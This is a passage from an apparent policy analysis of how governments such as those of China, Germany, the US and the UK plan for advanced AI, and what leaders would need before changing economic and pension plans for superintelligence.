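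Müller and Spielkamp's point that AGI is a choice applies more to some countries than to others. The United States and China can do a great deal to speed it up or delay it. Portugal can refuse data centres and argue for a treaty, but its voters can't decide what OpenAI trains in Texas. For most countries, the arrival of very capable AI is partly outside their control, and preparing for it doesn't mean consenting to it.

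### What the cases share and where they differ

Every government in these cases kept human work at the centre of its economic plans. China wants AI to create jobs, Germany ties pensions to earnings, and the Trump administration requires many people on Medicaid to work. *The Triple Revolution* and Plan A dropped the assumption that human work would stay central, as did left-wing theorists and members of Congress whose bills had little chance of passing. None of these proposals came from people who had a budget to balance.

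In most cases, politicians also gave responsibility for AI to whoever already handled something similar. Industry ministries received the investment plans, regulators the safety rules, and security agencies the hacking. Few politicians asked pension or income tax officials to do anything. The 1964 scare was an exception, because Congress gave one commission the whole subject, including jobs, incomes and education. That commission rejected the forecast but recorded its reasons.

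The cases differ most in what politicians knew and believed. Sunak and Vance had considered the possibility of superintelligence but did not plan for it. Von der Leyen and Sanders made bold forecasts but applied them to only part of their programmes. The expectations of China's leaders are unknown, and most members of the 33 parliaments have shown no sign of having considered superintelligence.

They would therefore need different things before changing their plans. The Office for Budget Responsibility could publish a scenario next year if it were willing to go beyond past growth rates. Vance would probably need to see AI replace workers on a large scale. Sanders already accepts the forecast, but he lacks the votes to pass his bills, and he has no pension policy that would work without jobs.
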